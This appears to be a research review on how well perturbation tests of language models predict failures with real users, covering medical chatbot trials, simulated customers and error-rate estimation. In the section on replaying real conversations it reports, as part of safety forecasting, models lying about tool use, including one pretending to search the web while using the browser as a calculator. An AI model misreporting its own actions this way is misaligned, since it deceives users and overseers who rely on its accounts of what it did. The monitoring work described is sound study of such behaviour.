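Large language models have read text from most domains, which could weaken the link between clean and shifted accuracy or make the distinction meaningless. The link has held for models fine-tuned on one task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD. All of them fell on a single line when their SQuAD scores were compared with their scores on Miller and colleagues' test sets. Image models pretrained on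 different image collections do not share one line. A possible explanation in the paper is that the text collections used for pretraining are more alike.

Such a line lets an operator estimate accuracy on new text without labels or edits. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that agreement between models follows a similar line. With 99 of the models from Miller and colleagues, agreement between pairs on SQuAD accounted for 94% of the variation in their agreement on Amazon reviews. An operator can therefore run several models on unlabelled new text, count how often each pair gives the same answer, fit the line for agreement, and use it to convert the clean scores into expected scores on the new text. For the Reddit and Amazon questions, the 2024 paper's estimates were off by about 4% of the true score, while methods based on the models' confidence were off by 7% to 35%. One serious limit is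 that the method was unreliable for ready-made models working from a prompt with no further training, which is how most people use a chatbot.

Researchers have had to decide for themselves what counts as new text for a chatbot. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) had to train a small model from scratch to study inputs that a model had never seen. It used stories written by GPT-4, which it assumed contained no typos. Calderon and colleagues treated a domain as new if the worked examples in the prompt came from a different one. By that definition, GPT-4's average loss was at most 3.1 points on any of the seven tasks.

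Recent evidence about large language models mostly concerns whether scores on different benchmarks rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for five benchmarks, though with only 19 models. Two earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between pairs of tests.

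A model that does well on one benchmark will therefore probably do well on another. A perturbation test for a chatbot, like one for a SQuAD model in 2020, has to add information beyond the general score. But these analyses do not compare clean text with shifted text.

Some evidence suggests that a general score is not enough for specialised work. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined 421 model configurations and used two methods to check whether economic benchmarks measure something separate from general ability, but the methods gave conflicting answers. The paper also describes EconEvals, a set of benchmarks for particular occupations. In most comparisons across ten models, these benchmarks predicted scores on GDPval, a collection of work tasks, at least as well as general benchmarks did.

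In 2026, classifiers trained for a single job still fail on new text. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) trained programs to tell AI-written text from human writing. On familiar kinds of text, most scored above 90 out of 100. When both the kind of text and the AI model that wrote it were new, average scores ranged from 81.1 on scientific writing to 43.3 on text from SQuAD, which Miller and colleagues had treated as the familiar starting point.

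## Do the same failures appear when real people use a working system?

The comparisons so far have been between sets of test items. Even when people typed, spoke or rewrote the text, they did so at a researcher's request and did not need the answer. The table lists four kinds of evidence about real use, ordered from least to most like ordinary use.

| Evidence | Who supplies the words | What happens after the system answers | Main weakness |
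|---|---|---|---|
| Collected inputs | People following a researcher's instructions | Nothing | The researcher decides what people ask |
| Simulated users | A language model playing a customer or patient | The model replies | The model may not behave like a person |
| Trials with real users | Recruited people | They reply, and follow or ignore the advice | Participants usually play a part |
| Logs and incident reports | People with their own purposes | They reply, give up or complain | Nobody has recorded the right answer |

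The order of the first two is debatable, since collected inputs come from people, while simulated users reproduce the back-and-forth of a conversation. Logs and incident reports also differ. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) gathered 199 failures from 107 users. Such a collection shows what kinds of failure people notice, but it can't give a failure rate because it leaves out the requests that succeeded.

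### Spoken requests without a conversation

In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) checked their perturbation-testing toolkit, LAUG, on what they call real users. They built it for assistants that help people find trains, restaurants and attractions. The model must turn each request into structured facts, such as a train with the destination Cambridge. LAUG edits the requests in four ways, and the table shows two models' F1 scores for extracting the facts from the edited requests. One of the models, MILU, is an older network with no general language training.

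| Requests | BERT | MILU |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.4 | 91.3 |
| Word edits, such as synonyms and new place names | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 88.5 | 87.2 |
| Synthetic voice and speech recogniser | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| Hesitations and self-corrections | 86.0 | 83.7 |
| Average of the four edits | 87.0 | 84.3 |
| Spoken by people | 65.2 | 63.6 |

For the last row, Liu and colleagues took 120 sets of facts from the test data and asked people to express each one aloud in two ways, in their own words. The speakers recorded themselves on their own computers, and a speech recogniser transcribed the 240 requests. These requests are collected input, like the recordings in *NoiseQA*, except that the speakers chose the wording. Nobody held a conversation with an assistant, so the study can't show whether the failures found by perturbation turn up in conversations.

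The edits badly underestimated how many points the models would lose on real spoken requests. Both models lost about four times as many points on these requests as on the average edit, and even the harshest edit caused less than half of the loss seen on spoken requests. Annotators had judged at least 95% of the edited requests reasonable, so plausible edits can still be far too mild. Liu and colleagues explain that one real request may contain several difficulties, while LAUG tests them separately. Human voices probably added to the loss too, as they did in *NoiseQA*.

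The types of failure matched better. Of the 48 requests that BERT got wrong, Liu and colleagues attributed 21 to varied phrasing, 14 to features of speech and 12 to noise, with some requests in more than one group. The other 14 were ordinary mistakes. About 70% of the failures belonged to types that LAUG imitates, though Liu and colleagues, who sorted them, also made the toolkit.

Training on LAUG's edits raised BERT's score by 4.1 points on the edited requests, recovering 64% of the loss, and by 3.9 points on the spoken ones, recovering only 14%. The number of failed requests fell from 48 to 44, a difference that could be due to chance. One request BERT still missed was "How much should I pay for the train ticket?", which contains no error.

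### Edited messages from patients

Medical advice allows a closer comparison, because researchers have both edited patients' messages and watched members of the public consult chatbots. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered messages in nine ways that should not affect the advice. They used simple rules to add typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or to put everything into capitals or lower case. They used a small language model to make other messages sound hesitant or dramatic, and to swap or remove the patient's gender. The messages came from Reddit posts and a set of cancer cases, and four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, answered them.

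A chatbot may change its advice when given the same message twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues counted only changes beyond that background rate. Advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed about 7 percentage points more often after the message was edited. The increase was 7.0 points for typos and 12.9 for dramatic wording. The share of patients wrongly told to stay at home, judged against doctors' answers, rose by about 4 points on average.

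Typos changed the advice but did not clearly shift it towards less care. Overall accuracy on the written messages hardly moved, so an average score would have hidden the changes, much as it did when Zhang and colleagues put invented words in front of benchmark questions.

Gourabathina and colleagues also ran about 1,300 medical cases in which a model played the patient. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points across seven edits and four formats, ranging from a written case to a conversation over several turns. The losses were very similar across edits. Swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy by 7.4 to 7.7 points, capitals by 6.9 to 8.0, and typos by 6.5 to 7.5. Because such different edits had nearly the same effect, something common to all the edited runs may be responsible, and the figures are a poor guide to which features of a message matter.

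No patient wrote the altered versions, and a language model sorted the advice into categories. Gourabathina and colleagues list edits made by people as a next step. It would also help to know how doctors respond to the same changes, since a shift in advice is less concerning if doctors make it too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) was designed to compare how doctors and models respond to changes of gender, style and format.

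### What went wrong with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in Britain, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

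Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then replaced the participants with language models playing patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient consulting a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person consulting a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

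People with a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group did, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, about 69% on average. Accuracy therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points by the time the chatbots made their suggestions, and by at least 34 more between those suggestions and the participants' final answers.

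The early losses came partly from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message gave only part of the necessary information in 16 of them. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could say. One person apparently held back details to test the chatbot's suggestions.

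Perturbation tests exclude incomplete descriptions because the text must keep everything needed to reach the correct answer. If a tester deleted symptoms, the right response would often be to ask the patient a question, which would get no credit on a test that scores only the final answer.

Tests that change only the input can't capture the losses that occur after the chatbot replies. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. A system can interpret a misspelled message correctly and give sound advice, but still fail because the person doesn't recognise which part of the advice matters.

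One failure did resemble what perturbation tests look for. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Gourabathina and colleagues' edits produced the same kind of instability, so the tests do point to a real weakness. However, both studies used GPT-4-era models, and neither measures how much of the harm to real users comes from wording and how much from breakdowns in communication.

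Standard tests did not show how large the problem was. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, models scored above 80% on these questions while people using those models scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario. Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real people would do. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people tended to score only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing an action and no higher at naming conditions.

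The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously, or might be too frightened to do either. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the trial gives no reason to assume that higher exam scores would bring similar improvements when real people use them.

### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

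Simulated users show the same weakness in customer service. In the τ-bench benchmark, an AI agent changes airline bookings and handles shop orders while a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The simulators were more cooperative, tended to give all their details at the start, and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

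The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the service, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably make better simulators, so developers can't assume that the next model will solve the problem.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, so the score depended partly on the simulator. They then grouped tasks by the agent's successes in five attempts with a simulated customer. The agent satisfied 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five (60%). With so few attempts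 per task, results at the extremes would move towards the middle even with a perfect simulator, but that doesn't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

Their study also tests a working agent with dialect speakers. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English, and the difference remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Participants typed their own messages, so the result reflects vocabulary, tone and habits that dialect rules omit. But Seshadri and colleagues compared different people rather than two versions of the same message, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from dialect itself. They also didn't test messages converted to dialect by rules, so the study can't show whether an artificial test would have predicted the gap.

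### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get much closer to deployment conditions by testing a model on messages that people have already sent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as making up facts or lying about using a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks live conversations, and the results are compared with the forecast.

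The study covers four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but fixed them before looking at the results. They compared the method with two simpler ones. One used "challenging prompts", real messages that OpenAI had kept because they had caused trouble before. The other was to assume that nothing would change from the previous model.

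| Question | Replayed conversations | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Did a rate that changed by half or more go up or down? | Right in 12 of 13 cases | Challenging prompts right in 7 of 13 |
| How close was the forecast rate for GPT-5.4? | Closer in 11 of 20 categories | Previous rate closer in the other 9 |

The replay predicted the direction of change well. Prompts chosen for their difficulty did little better than a coin toss at this, which is a warning for perturbation tests that keep only the items a model failed. The replay's forecasts of size were less impressive. They correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so anyone who knew which kinds of misbehaviour were common could have produced a high correlation. Averaged over all 20 categories, the replay did not beat the assumption that nothing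 would change (p = 0.66). Where rates had changed by at least half, its forecast was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and at worst by a factor of 21. In the worst case, Williams and colleagues expected GPT-5.4 to use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less. The method also misses anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

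Because the messages are real, they contain users' own misspellings, dialect and half-explained problems. A developer could test a typo benchmark directly by comparing failure rates on replayed messages with and without typos. Williams and colleagues instead sorted theirs by type of misbehaviour, and their categories don't include simply misunderstanding the user. They also replay only one reply at a time, so the forecasts can't show whether people then fail to supply a missing symptom or ignore good advice, the two breakdowns that contributed most to the medical chatbots' failures.

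Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of them on five OpenAI models. For each kind of misbehaviour, the models' ranking on WildChat agreed moderately with their ranking in live use (average rank correlation of 0.57). Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in conversations this old.

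### Tests compared with live experiments

Developers also compare offline scores with A/B tests, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. Published results differ on how well the two match, possibly because the offline scores were built from different things.

| Study | Offline score | Live outcome | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) | Model trained on users' reactions | Rate of "love" reactions | Correlation of 0.95 over 10 versions |
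| *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) | Classifier trained to predict engagement | Engagement | F1 of 81.1% on 113 comparisons, none in the wrong direction |
| *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) | Fixed coding benchmarks | Behaviour of Copilot users | No association passed the corrected significance test |

The two successful scores had learned from users' behaviour, and they predicted more behaviour of the same kind. The coding benchmarks, which are closer to a perturbation test, did not give GitHub a validated ranking of how versions would do with users. But the lack of significant results in a limited number of experiments does not prove the benchmarks useless, and a correlation from 10 versions has a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.99. None of the outcomes is an error rate. People may like a wrong answer, or stop using a correct one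 because it came too slowly.

### Why test scores rarely meet the logs

None of these developers' studies compares the drop in performance on typos, synonyms or dialect rules with a failure rate logged in real use, and there is almost no public evidence of that kind. Even the audit of Amazon's Rufus doesn't report a failure rate among customers.

Privacy is the most obvious obstacle. Sheahan and Carroll point out that AI companies usually can't share conversations with outside researchers, so the companies with the most at stake in the result hold the best evidence. The data they do publish is also selective. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, use through the interface that other companies build products on, and conversations with attached files.

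Access to logs would not be enough to measure a robustness gap, because a log records what someone typed and what the system replied, but not what the person meant. A grader can often spot a false claim to have searched the web from the log alone, but judging a reply to a garbled question requires knowing what the person meant to ask. Someone would also have to write a corrected version of each message, as people did for the tweets in MultiLexNorm.

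A perturbation test can look like a poor predictor if developers fix the failures it finds before release. Suppose a developer runs a typo test on five models, finds large gaps in two, and fixes them. All five will then handle typos about equally well in use, so the original test scores will not correlate with failures in the logs, even though the test was right about both models. A fair comparison would require rerunning the test on the released versions and comparing the new scores with the logs. It would also require many releases, because each one adds only one data point to the correlation.

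## What makes an artificial test a better or worse guide?

Most developers have no hand-corrected logs to compare with a perturbation test, so they have to judge the test by its design. The mismatches in translation, question answering and dialect suggest checking which errors the test contains and how many, whether people can still answer the edited questions, whether the model's training data included such errors, and how each kind of edit disrupts the model's processing.

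### Which errors the test contains

A test can't predict losses from errors that it leaves out. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise left out the two main causes of the German misspellings they examined, pronunciation and missing letters. Laugros and colleagues found that tests with more varied image corruptions agreed better with natural photographs.

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared a much wider range of changes to text. GPT-4o modified test items in up to 17 small ways, from dropping a letter to rewriting the text in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. People checked the modified items and discarded those that had become ambiguous, which left about 100 for each kind of change on each task. The table shows the percentage of model results that each change altered, counting new correct answers as well as new mistakes. The first two columns average eight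 models, from BERT to GPT-5, and the other two average the five large language models among them.

| Change | Finding names | Resolving pronouns | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capital letters | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Punctuation | 7.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Casual style | 8.8 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
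| Singlish | 8.5 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that models generally handle fluent changes, such as those of syntax or style, worse than corrupted text. The two exceptions they name are models that look for names, which rely on capital letters, and models that follow instructions, which sometimes confused an instruction written in capitals with an instruction about capitals. Their conclusion also covers negation, which the table omits because negating a sentence often changes the correct answer.

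The comparison doesn't separate the kind of change from its size. A spelling edit changes a letter or two in one word, while a rewrite in casual style or Singlish can change most of the sentence. The measure also doesn't subtract ordinary variation, so a model that answers the same question differently on two runs would score above zero even without an edit.

Even so, the results suggest that spelling tests are a less complete guide to larger models. On the mathematics problems, spelling edits changed 10% of results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 2% for the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Casual style changed 16% and 6%, respectively. Peters and Martins's swap test also underestimated how much GPT-3.5's performance dropped on tweets.

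### How much noise it adds

Even a test with the right errors will mislead if it adds far too many of them. Wu and colleagues altered 30% of the text in their artificial edits because that is the default in NLPAug, the software library they used. Romanou and colleagues used the AugLy library and set the chance of a typo at 50% per word.

In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) measured how often people make errors by counting the changes annotators made when correcting essays and web posts. The table compares some of their figures with the rates that testers chose.

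| Source | Share of words altered or wrong |
|---|---|
| Typo test, Romanou and colleagues | 50% |
| Artificial edits, Wu and colleagues | 30% |
| Typo tests, Zhao and colleagues | 10%, 40% and 70% |
| Czech web discussions | 15.6% |
| English essays by language learners | 6.6% to 11.7% |
| English essays by native-speaking students | 4.7% |

The error rates for people include grammar and punctuation mistakes, so the rate of misspellings alone is lower. People may misspell even fewer words in messages to a chatbot. In *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp, 9% of free-form queries contained spelling errors. If those queries averaged ten words (a length assumed for illustration) and misspellings occurred independently, just under 1% of the words would be misspelled.

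Testing at the error rate found in real use avoids having to guess how to scale down a result from a higher rate. Náplava and colleagues found that performance fell roughly in a straight line as errors rose to 30% of words. If that held for a chatbot, an 18-point drop at 30% would imply a 0.6-point drop at 1%. But Hu and colleagues found that the accuracy of more recent models hardly moved until about 12% of words contained an error, which would imply almost no drop at 1%.

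Náplava and colleagues also concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. This seems to contradict the importance of coverage, but all their mixes came from real writers, so they differed from each other much less than real misspellings differ from letter swaps. Error type still mattered for particular tasks. Wrong capitals did the most harm to programs that find names, and removing every accent from Czech text lowered a translation system's score by about 10 BLEU points.

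A noise rate also needs a unit. Chan and colleagues report results at 5%, 30% and 50%, but the rate is a share of characters for random characters and a share of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) for random tokens. When a program alters 5% of characters, about 23% of five-letter words contain an error ($1 - 0.95^5$). This probably explains part of why, at 5%, random characters changed GPT-2's output three times as much as random tokens did.

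### Broken questions

People should check the edited questions that a model failed as well as a random sample of all the edited questions, because ruined questions can be much more common among the failures. In a study by Wu and colleagues, readers could answer only 57% of the questions that GPT-3.5 had failed after an artificial edit. Suppose a program edits 1,000 questions and ruins 30 of them, and a model now gets 60 wrong that it previously got right. If all 30 ruined questions are among those 60, half of the failures are invalid although 97% of the edited questions are fine.

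Romanou and colleagues treated an edit as valid if it kept the information needed for the original answer, and they prevented the typo program from changing equations. They had GPT-5 judge random samples totaling 2,400 edited questions, and it passed 99.8% of them. The five it rejected included cases where an edit had broken up a phrase such as "greater than". By that count, broken questions could explain only about 0.2 of the 6 to 9 points that each model lost to the worst word-level edit.

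The people who checked smaller samples seem to have been stricter than the judge. They agreed with each other 89% of the time and with the judge 94% of the time. Since the judge rejected almost nothing, most of these disagreements with it were probably over questions that people rejected. If people rejected about 6% of the questions, broken questions could account for a large part of the loss.

### Errors the model has met before

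Large language models may have learned from web text that "definately" means "definitely". Zhao and colleagues suggest that such exposure is one reason their models coped better with typos modelled on human typing than with random ones. They also found that models were generally more robust in languages with plenty of training text. Wikipedia misspellings harmed performance in their tests, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because some of those edits had changed the meaning. A direct test would compare how often each misspelling appears in a model's training text with how much it harms performance. OLMo, one of the model families they tested, would suit this because its developers have published its training text.

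Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) studied familiarity in a different way in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*. They measured how easily a model learns to spot an alteration, which they call the alteration's learnability.

1. Give every text a random label, A or B, that has nothing to do with its content.
2. Alter some of the B texts, for example by adding keyboard typos.
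3. Train the model to predict the labels. The alteration is the only clue.
4. Test the model on B texts with and without the alteration. The difference in accuracy is the learnability.

They repeated this with between 0.1% and 100% of the B texts altered and combined the results into one learnability score. Separately, they trained each model on clean text for an ordinary task and measured how much accuracy it lost to the same alteration. Across four models and eight alterations, those that were easier to spot tended to reduce accuracy more. Spearman's correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 on film reviews, −0.70 on pairs of questions and −0.82 on Yelp reviews. Training on altered examples also helped most with the alterations that were easiest to spot.

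The easiest alterations to notice replaced letters with digits, as in "3as" for "was", or with similar-looking symbols. Misplaced spaces were the hardest to notice on average, and keyboard typos were in between. A test built from easily noticed edits will therefore tend to exaggerate the harm from less noticeable errors, although Zhang and colleagues did not test misspellings that people had made.

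Zhang and colleagues give two possible reasons why doubled punctuation and misplaced spaces were harder for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet to detect: these models may have encountered similar noise in training, or the edits may barely change how a model splits words into tokens. The results for TextRNN, an older network without such training, only partly fit the first explanation. It detected doubled punctuation more easily than the other three, as that explanation predicts, but had more trouble detecting misplaced spaces. The study covers older models and simple two-way classification, and the researchers say they have not shown that learnability causes the loss of accuracy.

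### What an edit does inside the model

A language model's tokenizer probably has a single token for "stone" but splits "stnoe" into fragments such as "st", "no" and "e". The model then has to recover the word from pieces that seldom occur together. A synonym or a wrongly chosen word usually consists of familiar tokens, so the model processes it easily and may treat it as the intended word.

Chan and colleagues compared the effects of such edits on small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-2 at a noise rate of 30%, the table shows how much the model's own continuation changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its prediction error, which is 3.92 on clean text.

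| Edit | Change in output | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled order | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Which edits seem most harmful depends on the measure. Letter-level edits changed the output most, but random tokens caused the largest prediction error. More noise doesn't always increase the error either. For random characters, prediction error fell from 7.21 to 6.73 when the rate rose from 30% to 50%.

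Letter-level edits also made the activity of the model's layers least similar to their activity on clean text. This may be partly because such edits change the number of tokens, so positions in the two texts no longer line up. For edits that keep the number of tokens the same, Chan and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) with its output on the clean text. Replacing the output of heads that tend to copy earlier tokens recovered more of the lost performance, but the experiment doesn't show that copying was the reason.

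Their most useful experiment for test design replaced tokens at the same positions in two ways, either with random tokens or with tokens an algorithm had selected to do as much harm as possible. At a 30% noise rate, GPT-2's prediction error was 8.52 with random tokens and 11.03 with selected ones, and the selected tokens did more harm in all six models. Two tests with the same noise rate and positions can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which replacement tokens they use.

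This may also explain why results for typos predict results for dictation so poorly. A letter swap produces strange fragments that the model has to repair, whereas a speech recogniser that transcribes "their" as "there" produces a normal word with nothing to mark it as a mistake. Tran found that such confusable words could change a model's answer without changing the number of tokens. Chan and colleagues' experiments used Wikipedia passages, not user messages, so they offer a possible reason why kinds of error differ but don't show how much a deployed assistant's performance would drop.

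### Building a test from real messages

A developer with access to users' messages can take most of the guesswork out of a perturbation test.

1. **Sample real inputs.** The sample should be random, since complaints and known failures would overstate how common each problem is.
2. **Count the errors by type and rate.** A spell-checker alone counts far too many. In *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts from programmers' code, one flagged close to 28,000 errors. Dropping capitalised words and words with underscores left 16,989, and a hand check of 200 found that only 33% to 40% of those were real, which implies a typo in about one prompt in eight. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses a rule-based grammar checker to count errors in real and simulated users' messages. That is safer for comparing two groups than for finding the true rate, because false alarms affect both groups.
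3. **Generate matching noise.** Náplava and colleagues built a tool for this, KaziText, which estimates the probability of each type of error from corrected writing and applies it to clean text. It also measures how much the error rate varies between sentences, since a few careless messages may contain most of the errors.
4. **Have people check the items.** They should answer the edited questions without seeing the originals, including the ones that the model failed.
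5. **Compare with a small labelled sample of real inputs.** People write a corrected version of each noisy message and record the right answer, and the model answers both versions.

A few hundred messages can be enough for the last step. Suppose a model is tested on 300 noisy messages and on corrected versions of the same messages. It fails 18 only in the noisy version and 6 only in the corrected version. The noise therefore lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. That is precise enough to show that an estimate of 18 points is far too high, but not to distinguish a loss of 3 points from one of 5. Since most messages contain no errors, it takes less work to label only the noisy ones and then weight the result by how common they are.

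A test is also a better guide when the model runs with the settings that users get. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering, its average loss from word-level edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. But Hu and colleagues found that reasoning removed most of the typo loss for Qwen3 8B.

### Adding up the expected loss

With these counts, a developer can estimate the loss in use. Let $s_k$ be the share of real inputs with error type $k$, and let $\ell_k$ be the loss in points on a test where every input has that type of error at a realistic rate. Then

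$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_k s_k\, \ell_k.$$

Here is the calculation for an invented shopping assistant. All the numbers are made up, and each message appears in only one row.

| Problem in the message | Share of messages | Measured loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0 points | 0 |
| One or two misspelled words | 9% | 2 points | 0.18 |
| Missing capitals or punctuation | 8% | 0.5 points | 0.04 |
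| Dictation errors | 3% | 14 points | 0.42 |
| Missing words, as in "jacket washable" | 2% | 20 points | 0.40 |
| All messages | 100% | | 1.04 |

Suppose a standard test with random letter edits in 30% of the words lowers the same assistant's score by 18 points. An operator with 100,000 messages a day who took that figure literally would expect 18,000 extra failures a day, but the weighted estimate is about 1,040. The standard test would also lead the operator to fix the wrong problem. Misspellings are the most common problem in the table but cause only 17% of the expected loss, while dictation errors and missing words cause 79%.

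The loss is uneven across users. Someone whose dictated messages always contain errors loses 14 points, which may matter more to the operator than the average loss of about one. The average is also uncertain because the figures used to calculate it are uncertain. If the shares come from 1,000 messages, the true share with dictation errors could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 4%, so that row would contribute between 0.28 and 0.56 points.

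### When the sum goes wrong

The sum leaves out any problem the developer didn't count. If another 1% of messages used product nicknames and the assistant lost 40 points on them, the true loss would be 1.44 points instead of 1.04. Only the comparison with real messages would reveal the difference.

Errors can also interact. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to questions for Qwen3 8B and found that some pairs cut its accuracy by as much as 45%, far more than either edit alone. The order of the edits mattered too. The edits were heavy, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to two small slips, but it does show that the combined loss can differ from the sum of the separate losses. Interactions may also explain part of the large loss on Liu and colleagues' spoken requests. In the invented example, a message with both dictation errors and missing words might lead to a loss of 50 points, rather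 than the sum of the two rows, 34. A developer can give common combinations their own rows, but even four problems make six possible pairs.

The hardest problem is that noisy messages may also contain harder questions. A worried customer may type carelessly and also have a complicated complaint. Zhang and colleagues point out that natural noise usually occurs with other features of a text, which is why they assigned their labels at random. In *WaLLM*, 11% of the questions were ambiguous because of missing context or spelling errors, and correcting the spelling would not supply the missing context.

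Suppose the assistant answers 90% of clean messages correctly and 80% of misspelled ones, but 84% of the misspelled ones after someone corrects them. Misspelling then accounts for 4 of the 10 points, and the other 6 arise because the misspelled messages contain harder questions. Comparing only clean and misspelled messages would overestimate the damage from spelling. Adding typos to ordinary benchmark questions might show a loss of 2 points and underestimate the damage, because a misspelling can do more harm when the question is already difficult. Testing the assistant on both the original and the corrected version of each real message separates the effect of spelling from that of difficulty.

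### What current tools standardise

The newest tools mainly make perturbation tests easier to repeat. Tran's *perturber*, from October 2026, offers 68 edits, each with a fixed definition and settings. The fixed definitions help because two studies that both report results for "typos" may have used different edits. Edits that don't rely on a language model also give identical output when run with the same seed. The "realistic typos" edit combines keyboard slips with common misspellings, phonetic errors and missing spaces, so it covers more of the errors people make than letter swaps do.

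The tool doesn't record how often people make each error. It counts an edit as in scope if a real user could produce it, including replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, which few customers do. Tran's evaluation covers repeatability, speed and whether edits keep the meaning of the text. A language model judged meaning in 313 pairs of texts made from six hand-picked inputs, and found that 74% of the word-level edits preserved it.

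*Brittlebench*, by Romanou and colleagues, standardises more of the process, including the benchmarks, the scoring and the amount of noise. For each group of edits, it reports the loss from the most harmful one, so its main figures lean towards the worst case. For most of the open models, it also attributes roughly half of the variation in each model's results to the edits. Romanou and colleagues treat that share as an upper limit because the model answered each question only once per edit, so the share includes ordinary variation between runs.

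Both Tran and Romanou et al. check whether their edits preserve meaning, but neither reports comparing the edits with real user messages. The typo rate in *Brittlebench* is adjustable, so an operator who has counted errors in real messages can lower it from 50%. KaziText takes its error rates from human writing, but its English rates come from students and language learners, so a chatbot's operator would first have to correct a sample of its own users' messages to estimate their error rates.
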